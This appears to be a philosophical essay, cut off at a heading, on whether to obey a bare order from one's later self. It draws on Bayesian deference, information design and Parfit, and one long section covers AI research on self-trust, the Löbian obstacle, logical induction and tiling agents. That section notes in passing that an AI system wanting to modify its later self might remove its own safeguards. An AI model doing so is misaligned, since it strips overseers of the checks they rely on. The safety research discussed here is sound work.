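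The converse is simple if there are only two options, such as resigning (R) and staying (S). Total Trust, applied to the difference R − S with a threshold of zero, implies that if you suppose the expert rates resigning at least as highly as staying, you should too. The same reasoning applies if the expert prefers staying. Either way, you expect the expert's choice to be at least as good as the alternative. Dorst and colleagues prove the equivalence for any finite number of options and possible worlds.

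The version with two options is just what the recipient of a bare order needs. Even if you can't identify the belief behind a sincere "Resign today", you can tell that the sender thinks resigning is at least as good as staying. If you totally trust the sender and share its values, you should then think so too. (You also learn that this sender chose to write, or managed to, which may be evidence of a different kind.)

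Trusting the sender about every separate claim isn't enough. Dorst had conjectured that it would be if the trust also covered conditional claims, such as how likely a takeover is if profits fall. The 2021 paper refutes this with an example in three possible worlds. Suppose the firm fails in the first, stagnates in the second and grows in the third, and that resigning is worth 29, −3 and −13 respectively, compared with staying.

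| The firm will | Your credence | Sender's credences in fail / stagnate / grow | Sender's estimate for resigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail | 0.17 | 0.45 / 0.10 / 0.45 | 6.9 |
| stagnate | 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.70 / 0.15 | 0.3 |
| grow | 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.10 / 0.60 | 0.6 |

The sender recommends resigning in all three worlds. Your estimate for resigning is −0.26, so you would stay. If you learned that the sender was confident of any claim, you would become at least as confident of it. But you already know the sender will tell you to resign, and you already think resigning is a mistake, so hearing the instruction gives you no reason to change your mind.

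Two further results make Total Trust more attractive as a standard for trusting yourself. You totally trust an expert exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, where "reasonable" covers a very wide class. And if you totally trust your own later opinions, a bookmaker can't guarantee that you lose, provided the menu of bets you're offered doesn't depend on what you come to think. This protection is weaker than the one Reflection gave, but you can have it even if your later self is modest.

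### Trust about careers but not about health

Hardly anyone deserves trust on every question. Dorst and colleagues distinguish global deference, which covers all of an expert's opinions, from local deference, which covers only some questions. You can defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain without deferring to her about whether to throw out last week's bananas. They also say that we defer to our future selves about how busy we will be next month, but not about how much we should work today.

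You defer locally to an expert on a question if you want the expert to make any decision whose outcome depends only on the answer to that question. This requires less than copying the expert's credences, even when the expert is certain of its own expertise. Adapting one of their examples, suppose there are four equally likely cases.

| The firm will | Later self's credence that it will fail |
|---|---|
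| fail | 1 |
| fail | 0.6 |
| survive | 0.6 |
| survive | 0 |

If you learn that your later self's credence in the firm's failure is 0.6, yours should be 0.5, since the firm fails in one of the two remaining cases. In Briggs's terms, you apply a discount of 0.1. But for any bet on the firm's failure, whatever the odds, you would do at least as well to let your later self decide as to decide now. You can therefore let a later self decide something even if you think its credences are slightly off.

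You can't tell from an unexplained instruction which questions it depends on. Suppose you expect to keep your good judgment about your career but to become a hypochondriac, like others in your family. "Resign today" may come from a later self who watched the firm go under, or from one who imagines that the office ventilation gave it asthma. You would trust your later self's judgment about the firm but not about your health. If the instruction had been "Resign today, the firm is failing", you would have known that it depended on the judgment you trust.

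### How reliable does the order have to be?

Even without that knowledge, you can treat the instruction as a signal and ask how often your later self would send it in error. Keep the figures from the beginning of the section, and suppose that the later self would send "Resign today" in 90% of cases where resigning is better and in 5% of cases where it isn't. After the message arrives, your credence that resigning is better should be

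(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 2/3

Obeying is then worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 20 = 60. Resigning without any message was worth −8.

The 5% is the doubtful figure, so it is worth seeing how much of it you could get wrong.

| Rate of false orders | Credence that resigning is better | Value of obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.13 | −5 |
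| 90% | 0.10 | −8 |

Obeying remains the best choice until the rate of false orders reaches 50%. If you thought hypochondria would raise the rate from 5% to 20%, the order would be wrong two times out of three, but you should still resign, because a one in three chance of gaining 100 outweighs a two in three chance of losing 20. In the last row, the order carries no information, like the order from the depressed later self.

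Let p be your credence beforehand that the act is better, t and f the rates of true and false orders, G the gain if the act is better and L the loss if it isn't. You should obey as long as

p × t × G ≥ (1 − p) × f × L

Only the ratio of t to f matters, so a later self that could hardly ever get a message through would deserve the same trust if its false orders were rarer in the same proportion.

Burning the manuscript requires a much more reliable sender. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that burning it is better, with a gain of 100 if so and a loss of 500 if not. If the sender would give the order in 90% of the cases where burning is better, obeying is reasonable only if it would also give the order in fewer than about one in 550 of the cases where burning is not better. Few people could claim to know themselves well enough to count on an error rate that low.

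Game theorists call this inequality an obedience constraint. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) survey a literature that grew partly out of Roger Myerson's work on communication in games. In their set-up, an "information designer" can't force anyone to act, but can recommend actions according to a rule that depends on the facts. The rule is obedient if everyone who receives a recommendation finds that no other action would serve them better, given what they learn from the recommendation.

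In their main example, a firm can invest or not. Investing loses 1 if conditions are bad and gains x if they are good, where x is less than 1, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. Without advice, it wouldn't invest. A government wants as much investment as possible. It can recommend investing whenever conditions are good, and also in a fraction x of the cases where they are bad. If x is 0.55, about 35% of its recommendations to invest are mistakes from the firm's point of view, and the firm still has no reason to disobey. So even if a recommendation is worth following, that doesn't show that the recommender is careful or shares your goals.

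The government commits to its rule in advance and the firm knows the rule, but your later self has made no such commitment, so you have to estimate t and f from what you know of your own habits.

### What would the reasons add?

If you only have to choose between resigning and staying, knowing the reasons may make little difference to your decision. Suppose your later self could send either of two longer letters, one that would leave you 90% confident that resigning was better and one that would leave you 30% confident. With the utilities above, you should resign whenever your confidence is more than 1/6, so you would resign after reading either letter. If your later self replaced both letters with "Resign today", your confidence would be between 30% and 90%, and you would still resign.

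Bergemann and Morris use this argument to justify studying recommendations alone. Any message leads to some action, so we can label the message with that action. Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, work out exactly when this is legitimate. For a recipient whose choice depends only on their beliefs and circumstances, a bare recommendation can always replace a richer message if any act that is best at two states of belief is also best at every mixture of them. Anyone who maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way meets this condition.

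Someone who minds not knowing may refuse an unexplained order even if she would follow it whichever explanation she was given. For example, she might leave her firm happily if she were sure it was failing, or if she were sure it would thrive without her, but be unable to bear leaving without knowing which. She would resign if given either explanation, but not on the order alone. This may be partly why people refuse to act without being given reasons, and it needn't be irrational, since the uncertainty itself makes leaving worse for her.

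For everyone else, the main use of reasons is to catch mistakes. If your letter had mentioned an empty pension fund, you could have checked the fund. With a 5% rate of false orders, a check that settled the matter would raise the value of your decision from 60 to about 67, because you would avoid the one in three chance of losing 20. At a 50% rate, the check would add about 17, the most it can add with these figures. Reasons help most when you are undecided about obeying, and less when you already trust the sender or have decided to ignore the order. By Good's theorem, you should ask for reasons whenever asking has no downside, but here it may have one, because the order includes the word "today".

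Reasons also help you adapt to news. Suppose that just after the letter arrives, you hear that a buyer has rescued the firm, and that this news is five times as likely if staying is better. Without the letter, the news would reduce your credence that resigning is better from 10% to about 2%. Whether the letter should raise that figure depends on whether the sender knew about the rescue, which you could learn from one line of explanation. If the sender knew, and its orders are as reliable as before, your credence should be about 29%. Obeying is then worth about 14, so you should still resign. If the sender didn't know and would have written the same thing anyway, your credence should stay at 2%, and resigning would leave you about 17 worse off.

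Murra-Anton and colleagues allow for a sender who can't see the recipient's circumstances, but then a recommendation has to be a whole plan, such as "Resign unless a buyer has turned up". Bergemann and Morris show how the recipient's own evidence limits what a sender can get them to do. In their example, giving a firm a private signal that is right 60% of the time makes no difference, because the signal is too weak to change what the firm would do by itself. If the signal is right 70% of the time, the firm rejects some recommendations it would otherwise have followed. A later self has an advantage over most advisers, since it may remember what you knew tonight and have taken it into account. If it has forgotten, it is in the same position as any other sender who can't see your circumstances.

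In all these calculations, the order is one more piece of evidence, added to your own reasons. Whether it could replace those reasons is a question about authority.

### What does silence reveal?

The absence of reasons is evidence too. Economists have mostly studied this kind of silence in sellers. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model will cost less over its lifetime. A sensible customer will wonder what other charts he could have brought.

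Milgrom was one of several economists who argued that silence should give such people away. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how this works for firms. The firm with the best news discloses it, so investors infer that any silent firm has something worse. The firm with the second-best news therefore does better to disclose too, and the same reasoning applies to each firm in turn until all have disclosed. The argument assumes that disclosure is cheap and that the audience can check it.

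Unlike a seller, a later self who shares your values has no motive to hide bad news from you. It wants you to make the right choice and knows that a good reason would help. If it could easily have given you a reason you could check, but didn't, the most likely fault is poor judgement. It may have had no reason that would have survived the check.

How much a missing reason matters depends on how strongly you would have expected one. Imagine a long letter containing the order and nothing else of substance. Suppose that 95% of correct orders in letters like this come with a checkable reason, and only 10% of mistaken ones do. Before you noticed that the reason was missing, the odds that the order was correct were 2 to 1. A correct order lacks such a reason 5% of the time and a mistaken one 90% of the time, so the odds fall to 1 to 9. Your credence is back to 10%, where it was before the letter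 arrived, and you should stay in the job.

If the message was a telegram with room for only two words, any order would come without reasons, whether or not it was correct. The lack of reasons would then be no evidence about whether the order is correct, and your credence should remain 2/3. The same is true of a message that the sender plainly wrote in a hurry. You can often tell from the message itself whether the sender had room or time to say more.

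Your future self can also have innocent reasons for silence that you can't see. *Silence is Safest* notes that defendants often decline to speak and politicians don't always release their tax returns, even though people draw unflattering conclusions. It suggests that silence may be the safe choice when a speaker doesn't know what the audience wants. At sixty, you may have the same deepest values but no longer remember whether a piece of news would have encouraged or frightened you at thirty. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. When he says nothing, buyers can't assume the worst, because they can't tell whether his results were bad or unclear. Likewise, your later self may have a sound judgement that it can't put into a form you could check, such as a sense of how unhappy the job was making you.

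The hardest case is one where knowing the reason would do harm. Good's theorem, by which free information never makes you worse off on average, doesn't apply here because a harmful reason breaks one of its conditions. Knowing the reason might change the facts, as Costello's test did to the match. If you learned that the finance director was going to confess on Thursday, you might let something slip, and he might run. Or knowing it might damage your reasoning. A diagnosis could make you panic so much that you made bad decisions about everything else that week. The manuscript could be dangerous because of something in the ninth chapter whose use you haven't noticed, and the sender couldn't explain the danger without pointing out that use to you.

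An unsound sender could claim to have a secret reason as easily as a sound one, so the claim alone is little evidence that the sender is sound. But a sender with room to write could say that it was holding something back, and add whatever it safely could about when it was writing and how it reached its view. So if your later self fills four pages with family news and then tells you to burn the manuscript without explanation, you should trust the order less than if only the order had got through.

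## Can an ideal reasoner trust a later self it cannot predict?

Even a later self with unlimited space to write might be unable to give you reasons you could check, because ten years of thought could have led it to conclusions you couldn't reproduce in an evening. Researchers who study artificial agents have asked whether a perfectly rational agent could trust such a successor, since an agent that rewrites its own program, or just keeps thinking, always hands control to a successor of this kind.

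The difficulty takes its name from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. If you could predict every move of a chess player stronger than you, you could play just as well by making those moves. So you can't foresee all the choices of a more capable successor, and any trust you place in it has to rest on its general features. In *Vingean reflection* (2016), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, and this justified their belief that it would try to win and would reason well about how to do so.

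A single mind can also trust its later thinking without being able to predict it. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what she will think of, but she must expect that she will still be trying to win, or she would do better to move at once. Similarly, when you sleep on a decision, you trust your later self to make it well without knowing what you will choose.

### Trust by proof alone

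In a 2013 draft paper, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked at what this kind of trust would require of an agent that acts only on proofs. In a simplified version, the agent performs an act only if it has proved that the act is safe, using a fixed formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. Tomorrow's self will use the same system and follow the same rule. Today's self can't list tomorrow's acts, so it has to reason about them in general:

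1. Whatever tomorrow's self does, it will first have proved in T that the act is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever tomorrow's self does will be safe.

The first step follows from the rule. The agent acts only on proofs in T, so it must also prove the second step in T. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents this, even though today's self relies on T for everything it does. Under the theorem, T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only if it already proves A.

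The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let A be "resigning on Friday is safe", and suppose that T proves "if A is provable, then A is true". We can use a technique of Gödel's to write a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then A".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then T proves "if L is provable, then A". T can also verify the proof of L, so it proves "L is provable". Together these give a proof of A.
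2. So if L is provable, A is provable. By our first supposition, A is then true.
3. We have now shown, using only what T can prove, that if L is provable, then A. But that is what L states, so we have proved L.
4. Since L is provable, A follows.

The agent has "proved" that resigning is safe without learning anything about the firm. If it could prove the second step for every claim, it could prove every claim in the same way, including that 0 = 1. A consistent agent can therefore prove that T is right about a claim only when it can prove that claim. It could endorse an act of tomorrow's self that it had already proved safe, but doing so would not require trust.

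LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines the Löbian obstacle as the inability to form this proof-based trust in a successor. T can prove that certain weaker systems are sound, so the agent could avoid the obstacle by handing over to a self that uses one of them. But that self could endorse only a successor with an even weaker system, so an agent that replaced itself every day would steadily lose mathematical ability.

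The obstacle arises even if tomorrow's self is flawless and wants exactly what today's self wants, which suggests that the mistake is demanding a proof. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, that people have no built-in axiom of self-trust and trust themselves only as far as their record supports it. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from that observation.

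### Learning to trust your own calculations

Standard probability theory requires you to be certain of every logical truth, so it can't represent someone changing their mind by working something out. If your later self has the same evidence as you but has thought about it for longer, the usual proofs of Reflection don't cover your change of mind.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that learns by calculating. Each day it revises the probabilities it gives to mathematical claims. For instance, when it has no quick way to work out very distant digits of pi, it learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7.

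The reasoner sets its probabilities by simulating a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the claim. The traders are computer programs that search for mispriced shares. The prices must prevent any trader with limited computing power from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets this condition a logical inductor, and they describe a program for one, which proves that it can exist.

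Over time, a logical inductor's probability for a claim comes to match the probability it expects to have on a given later day. This resembles the averaging rule that follows from Reflection, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that it isn't yet trust. For the expert who is always 80% confident in the wrong answer about the firm, you expect a credence of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 that the firm is sound. This matches your own credence exactly, yet you would bet against the expert every time.

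The self-trust theorem rules this out. Garrabrant and colleagues give a rough version of it:

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here φ is a claim, P_later(φ) is the probability the reasoner will give φ on a later day, and E_now(φ | …) is the probability it gives φ now, supposing that what follows the bar is true. Conditional on later giving φ a probability above p, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of at least p, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero over time. For example, if it supposes that it will one day be more than 95% confident of a claim it now doubts, then under that supposition it gives the claim a probability of at least about 95%. A related theorem covers estimates of quantities, such as the value of a bundle of goods. These results are similar in form to Total Trust, but the reasoner comes to satisfy them by learning.

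The exact theorem allows a sensible exception. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a friend with a brain scanner that can read your credences asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Becoming confident in the claim makes it false, and coming to doubt it makes it true. A logical inductor's probability settles so close to 80% that no efficient trader can predict which side it will land on. But if you suppose today that your probability will be exactly 80% tomorrow, the claim is false on that supposition, so your conditional probability for it today should be 0, not 80%. To allow for this, the theorem uses a blurred threshold instead of a sharp one. The reasoner then trusts its later opinion on ordinary matters but can still recognize that its later self will be wrong about a claim like this.

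Christiano doesn't find such cases especially troubling. He thinks you should treat your own judgement like that of a wise peer, as evidence that further information can outweigh. Sometimes that information is the fact that you hold the opinion. If you learn that you are 49% confident of "I give this sentence a probability below 50%", you can conclude that the sentence is true and change your mind.

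A logical inductor can come to trust a formal system in a similar way. Suppose a computable rule sets a proof length for each day. However fast that length grows, the inductor eventually becomes almost certain each day that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction within that day's length. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length. This trust is weaker than the kind Löb's theorem forbids, but it is enough to act on.

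The theorem doesn't settle what to do about a letter, though. It concerns an endless series of claims, one for each day, and permits any finite number of mistakes, so a single order about a manuscript could be one of those mistakes. The later self it describes is the same program after running for longer, which hasn't been drugged or lost what it learned. The theorem doesn't help you decide whether your own later self resembles that one.

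### When would you leave your later self alone?

Demski and colleagues say that one time slice of an agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity. Ulysses, for example, distrusted his later self, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Demski and colleagues are interested in safety, since an AI system that wanted to change its later self might remove its own safeguards. They also apply the definition to trust between people and machines.

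This is a weak notion of trust, because you would count as trusting a later self whose choices made no difference to you. It also depends on which modifications are available. You might leave a later self alone if you could only disable it completely, but not if you could forbid it one particular act.

Some agents distrust a later self that knows more and has the same values. In the counterfactual mugging problem, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you know the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $10, so you should refuse according to both evidential decision theory and its main rival, causal decision theory. If you followed either theory and knew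 all this before the toss, you would want to force your later self to pay.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned which situation it would be in. It pays the $10 willingly, so its earlier self has no reason to force it.

In Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, an agent chooses the best response to each situation separately, which can go wrong when the choices have to fit together. Suppose you press a red or a green button, forget which one you pressed, and then choose again, knowing that this is your second choice. You get $10 if you press green both times, $5 if you press red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the chance that you press green on the other occasion is q, pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). Red is better whenever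 q is less than 1/3, so an agent that expects to press red will press red, even though two greens would pay twice as much. Dai fixed this in a later version, UDT 1.1, by having the agent choose a complete policy, which assigns a response to every situation.

Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies a later self, provided the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Ulysses's world is fair in this respect if he would do just as well by choosing to stay at the mast with the ropes loose, but it would be unfair if the gods rewarded sailors for being tied up. The result holds because, in a fair world, any policy that binds a later self has an equally good counterpart in which the later self freely does the same thing.

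Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this short proof. The agent picks all its responses in one enormous calculation, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. This also violates the Vingean principle, because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do.

A UDT 1.0 agent is a better test because it chooses each response without knowing the others. But it needs a second assumption to exclude traps like the two buttons. The assumption is that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response in that policy, considered on its own, also looks at least as good as the one the agent gives. The trap violates this because pressing green both times is better than pressing red both times, but green looks worse each time.

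Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either. Suppose it did in some situation. Its actual policy would then include a modification, and by fairness a counterpart policy without modifications would be just as good. By the second assumption, the counterpart's response in that situation would look at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the supposition.

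Demski and colleagues criticize this proof too. The agent trusts itself only because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. The proof doesn't explain how the agent could reach that view by reasoning about how it makes decisions.

### Looking for a better proof

Their third theorem tries to supply the explanation. It limits each modification to changing one response in some other situation, and it doesn't allow one modification to force another. Suppose that you are wondering tonight whether to bind your Friday self to resign. The argument goes like this:

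1. By a more detailed fairness assumption, binding your Friday self is worth the same as only pretending to bind it, if it would resign anyway.
2. That combination can't be better than the best pair of choices for tonight and Friday, where tonight's choice involves no binding.
3. You expect to do at least as well as that best pair if you make the best choice tonight and your Friday self makes whichever choice belongs to the pair, even though you don't know which one it is.
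4. The choice that looks best on Friday taken by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
5. You know that your Friday self will make the choice that looks best, so you can simply leave it to do so.

You therefore have no reason to bind your Friday self, and you have worked this out without predicting its choice. The argument's last step doesn't apply to Ulysses, because Circe has told him that his later self won't make the choice that looks best by his present standards.

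The third step is the weakest. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax", where "argmax" means the option that scores highest. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. To see how it could fail, suppose you think resigning on Friday would be worth 50 and staying would be worth nothing, even if your Friday calculation favoured staying. You are only 80% sure that the calculation will favour resigning, so leaving the choice to Friday is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, and you would rather bind yourself now and get 50. The assumption excludes cases like this, which are the cases in which someone doubts their own later reasoning. It therefore provides a large part of the trust that the theorem was meant to explain.

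A follow-up manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to use weaker assumptions. It doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed. Its first result is that if leaving the choice open falls short of the best pair by at most ε, binding yourself can look better by at most ε. In the example, ε is 10. The manuscript then argues that an agent that keeps testing its estimates against the rewards it receives can reduce the average shortfall to zero over time.

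That result needs further conditions. One is that tonight's choice should carry no information about Friday's. Suppose an act tonight is worth 0.9 if you choose well on Friday and 0.2 if you choose badly, while an alternative is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first act is better in each case. But if choosing it is a sign that you will choose badly on Friday, and choosing the alternative is a sign that you will choose well, the first act will seem to be worth 0.2 and the alternative 0.8. Even if the conditions hold, an agent can make serious errors while its average shortfall goes to zero. This would be true of an agent that blundered on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on, and it might burn its manuscript on one of those days.

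Demski and colleagues hope to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches. A serious difficulty is that an updateless agent judges its plans by its original credences, and a logical inductor's original credences can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns later unless it has good reason not to.

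They illustrate this with a version of the mugging in which the coin may be biased and Omega first shows you some practice tosses. If Omega's reward depends on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the reward depends on how often you would pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet shown how to make an agent draw this distinction for things it learns by calculation. (An updateless agent would also choose in advance how to answer each message it might get from its future.)

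### From leaving it free to doing as it says

Suppose someone solved all these problems. You would then have a later self that you didn't want to modify, but you wouldn't yet have a reason to obey it. The trust theorems compare two expected utilities:

E(u | my Friday self chooses freely) and E(u | I fix its choice tonight)

When the order "Resign today" arrives, you have to compare two others:

E(u | I resign tonight, having received the order) and E(u | I stay, having received the order)

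In the first comparison, your later self acts later, on the evidence it has then, while in the second you act now, on the evidence you have now. A person could be glad to let her Friday self decide what to do on Friday and still refuse to let it decide what she does tonight.

To connect the two, imagine a switch on your desk. While it is on, your later self controls what you do tonight, and its order to resign will take effect without your help. Turning the switch off is a modification in Demski and colleagues' sense, since it overrides your later self's choice. If you don't prefer to turn the switch off after reading the order, you trust your later self about this act. You should then be willing to resign without the switch, if three other conditions hold.

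The order has to match what the sender would do with the switch, and senders can exaggerate. A later self that remembers you as timid might write "Resign today" in the hope that you will at least ask for a month's leave, although it would choose the leave if it were in control. The outcomes you compare also have to be the same. If resigning of your own accord would be worse for you than having the switch do it, perhaps because you would blame yourself afterwards, the world isn't fair in the theorems' sense and the two choices can differ.

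Finally, in deciding how far to trust the sender, you have to account for anything you know tonight that the sender doesn't, such as news of a rescue. The self-trust theorem applies when you suppose only that you will later hold a certain opinion, so it doesn't require you to follow that opinion when you also have such news.

Your decision about the switch can depend on the order, because you have already read it. Suppose you expect your later self to make 100 decisions for you, of which 99 will gain you 2 each and one will lose you 50. If you had to leave it in charge of all of them or none, you would choose all, for an expected gain of 198 − 50 = 148. But if you can tell that the order on your desk is the bad one, you should turn the switch off for tonight. Trusting a later self in general therefore doesn't oblige you to follow every order it gives.

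Logical induction is closer to what you need here because it deals with particular opinions. If a logical inductor supposes that it will later rate resigning above staying, it will now think resigning at least as good, apart from the long-run errors, much as under Total Trust. But this doesn't settle how it should respond to receiving the letter, which may carry information beyond the opinion itself, such as which of its later selves was most eager to write.

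All of this assumes a single utility function, u, which the agent uses to rank tonight's acts and expects its Friday self to use to rank Friday's acts. A sender with a different utility function could satisfy the self-trust theorem and correctly predict every consequence of your resignation, but you could learn from its order only which act was best by its own ranking.

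## What if your later self wants different things?

A later self can disagree with you because it knows more or because it wants different things, and a short message doesn't show which. Suppose you work mainly to keep your family secure. One later self has seen the pension fund run out of money, and it writes "Resign today" because your family will be safer if you find another job before your colleagues start looking. Another has lost interest in security and wishes you had spent those years painting, so it also writes "Resign today". You would agree with the first self if you knew everything it knows, but you could know everything the second knows and still want to stay.

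With a short explanation, you could often tell whether the order came from a later self who shares your values or one whose values have changed. Without one, you have to estimate how likely each is. Suppose, as before, that resigning has a 10% chance of gaining you 100 and otherwise loses you 20, and that a later self with your values sends the order in 90% of the cases where resigning is better and 5% of the others. Suppose also that a later self with changed values would send it in every case.

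| Chance that the sender's values have changed | Credence that resigning is better | Value of obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 60 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 29 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 8 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.13 | −4 |

So you can obey as long as the chance that the sender's values have changed is no more than about one in two. To obey the order to burn the manuscript, you would need that chance to be below about one in 550, even if a sender with your values would never give the order by mistake.

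In this table "better" means better by your present values. Several philosophers think that your present values shouldn't be the only ones to count.

### The Russian and his wife

The best-known example of someone who expects his values to change comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes and criticizes it. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as only a "corrupted later self".

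In middle age he does ask, and she refuses. She thinks she made her promise to the young man, who no longer exists, and that her present husband can't release her from it. Parfit approves. He thinks psychological connectedness, such as shared memories, intentions and character, is what matters in a person's survival, and that it comes in degrees. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) had already argued that weak connections between a person's earlier and later selves can make past commitments less binding.

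Beck replies that the argument proves too much. If the middle-aged man is a different self who can't release the wife, then the young man had no business giving away an inheritance that would belong to that different self. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so perhaps the promise no longer binds her. If her husband's change of heart amounts to his death, she is now his widow, and the document requires the consent of his wife. Beck also points out that a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories, projects and traits. (Which self has the right to decide is a question about authority.)

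Suppose instead that on the evening he is due to sign, the young man receives a verified letter from his middle-aged self: "Don't sign." He already expected to feel that way one day. If his ideals were certain to fade, he would get the same letter whether the gift was going to help the peasants or ruin them, so, like Ulysses, he could ignore it. But his ideals may have survived, and the older man may be writing to protect the peasants, who lost the land to moneylenders within five years of the gift. Even if the letter mentioned the moneylenders, the young man couldn't be sure of the motive, because a landowner who wanted to keep his estate might invent that story.

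### Can a future desire be a reason now?

Suppose the young man knew that his ideals would fade. Would the older man's wishes still give him some reason not to sign? *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defines Humeanism as the view that you have a reason to do something if and only if it fulfils, or is a means to fulfilling, a desire you have now. On this view, a future desire matters only if you care about it today. You might resign because you want your later self to be happy, but its wanting you to resign doesn't by itself give you a reason.

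In Thomas Nagel's objection, you now want to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but by tomorrow you will no longer want it. Nagel considers this a clear case of irrationality, though Humeanism seems to endorse it because the desire is a current one. The 2002 paper replies that Humeanism, correctly understood, can make sense of both prudence and acting on present desires about the future. Parfit made a related objection to subjectivism, the broader view that reasons depend on what people desire. According to Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Parfit's objection is that subjectivists can't explain why reasons you will have later already have authority over you. Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right about our intuitions, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have such authority.

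"Sometimes" seems right, and two examples from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) suggest when. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety if he pays £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, though he knows he will want his children to have the money when he retires. Erik should consider what he will enjoy at ninety, since enjoyment is the point of the trip. Neither Fernando nor the Russian is giving for the sake of enjoyment, so expecting to lose interest doesn't undermine their reasons in the same way.

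"Resign today" could reflect a change in your tastes or in your values. If your later self means that in ten years you will care more about free mornings than about a large salary, you should listen, because it is describing the tastes of the person who will have those mornings. If it means that paid work is vanity, you needn't accept that view just because you will one day hold it.

### Desire Reflection

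Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, considers a stricter rule, modelled on van Fraassen's rule for beliefs. He calls it Desire Reflection:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to you now, Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to you later, and E₁ is your present expectation. The rule allows your tastes to change. You can prefer the taste of bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But the rule forbids wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

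People who break the rule can lose money, as Pierino did with his marbles. In Arntzenius's example, you pay 10 cents today to change your order for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, then pay another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and decline the first switch, but he still finds predictable reversals worrying.

If the full rule applied to the Russian, he would have to value his estates today as he expects to value them in middle age. This is as hard to accept as having to believe now that you can fly because you will take LSQ tonight. Arntzenius needs only a weaker rule, which forbids only violations that result merely from conditionalizing on evidence. He supports it by describing a friend who started with your degrees of belief and has your utilities. The friend learns something new and can advise you how to act, but can't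 tell you what they learned. Arntzenius thinks you should surely follow the advice, and that the same goes for a future self who differs from you only in having more information.

The friend is like a later self of sound judgment who sends only a two-word telegram, so on this view you should obey "Resign today" if your later self has simply learned more. *Desire Reflection*, an online note on the principle, derives a version of it from Reflection about beliefs. But the proof assumes that the later desire will be a rational response to new information. It therefore doesn't help if you suspect that your later self's ends have changed, and the telegram doesn't show whether they have.

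### Being glad you did it

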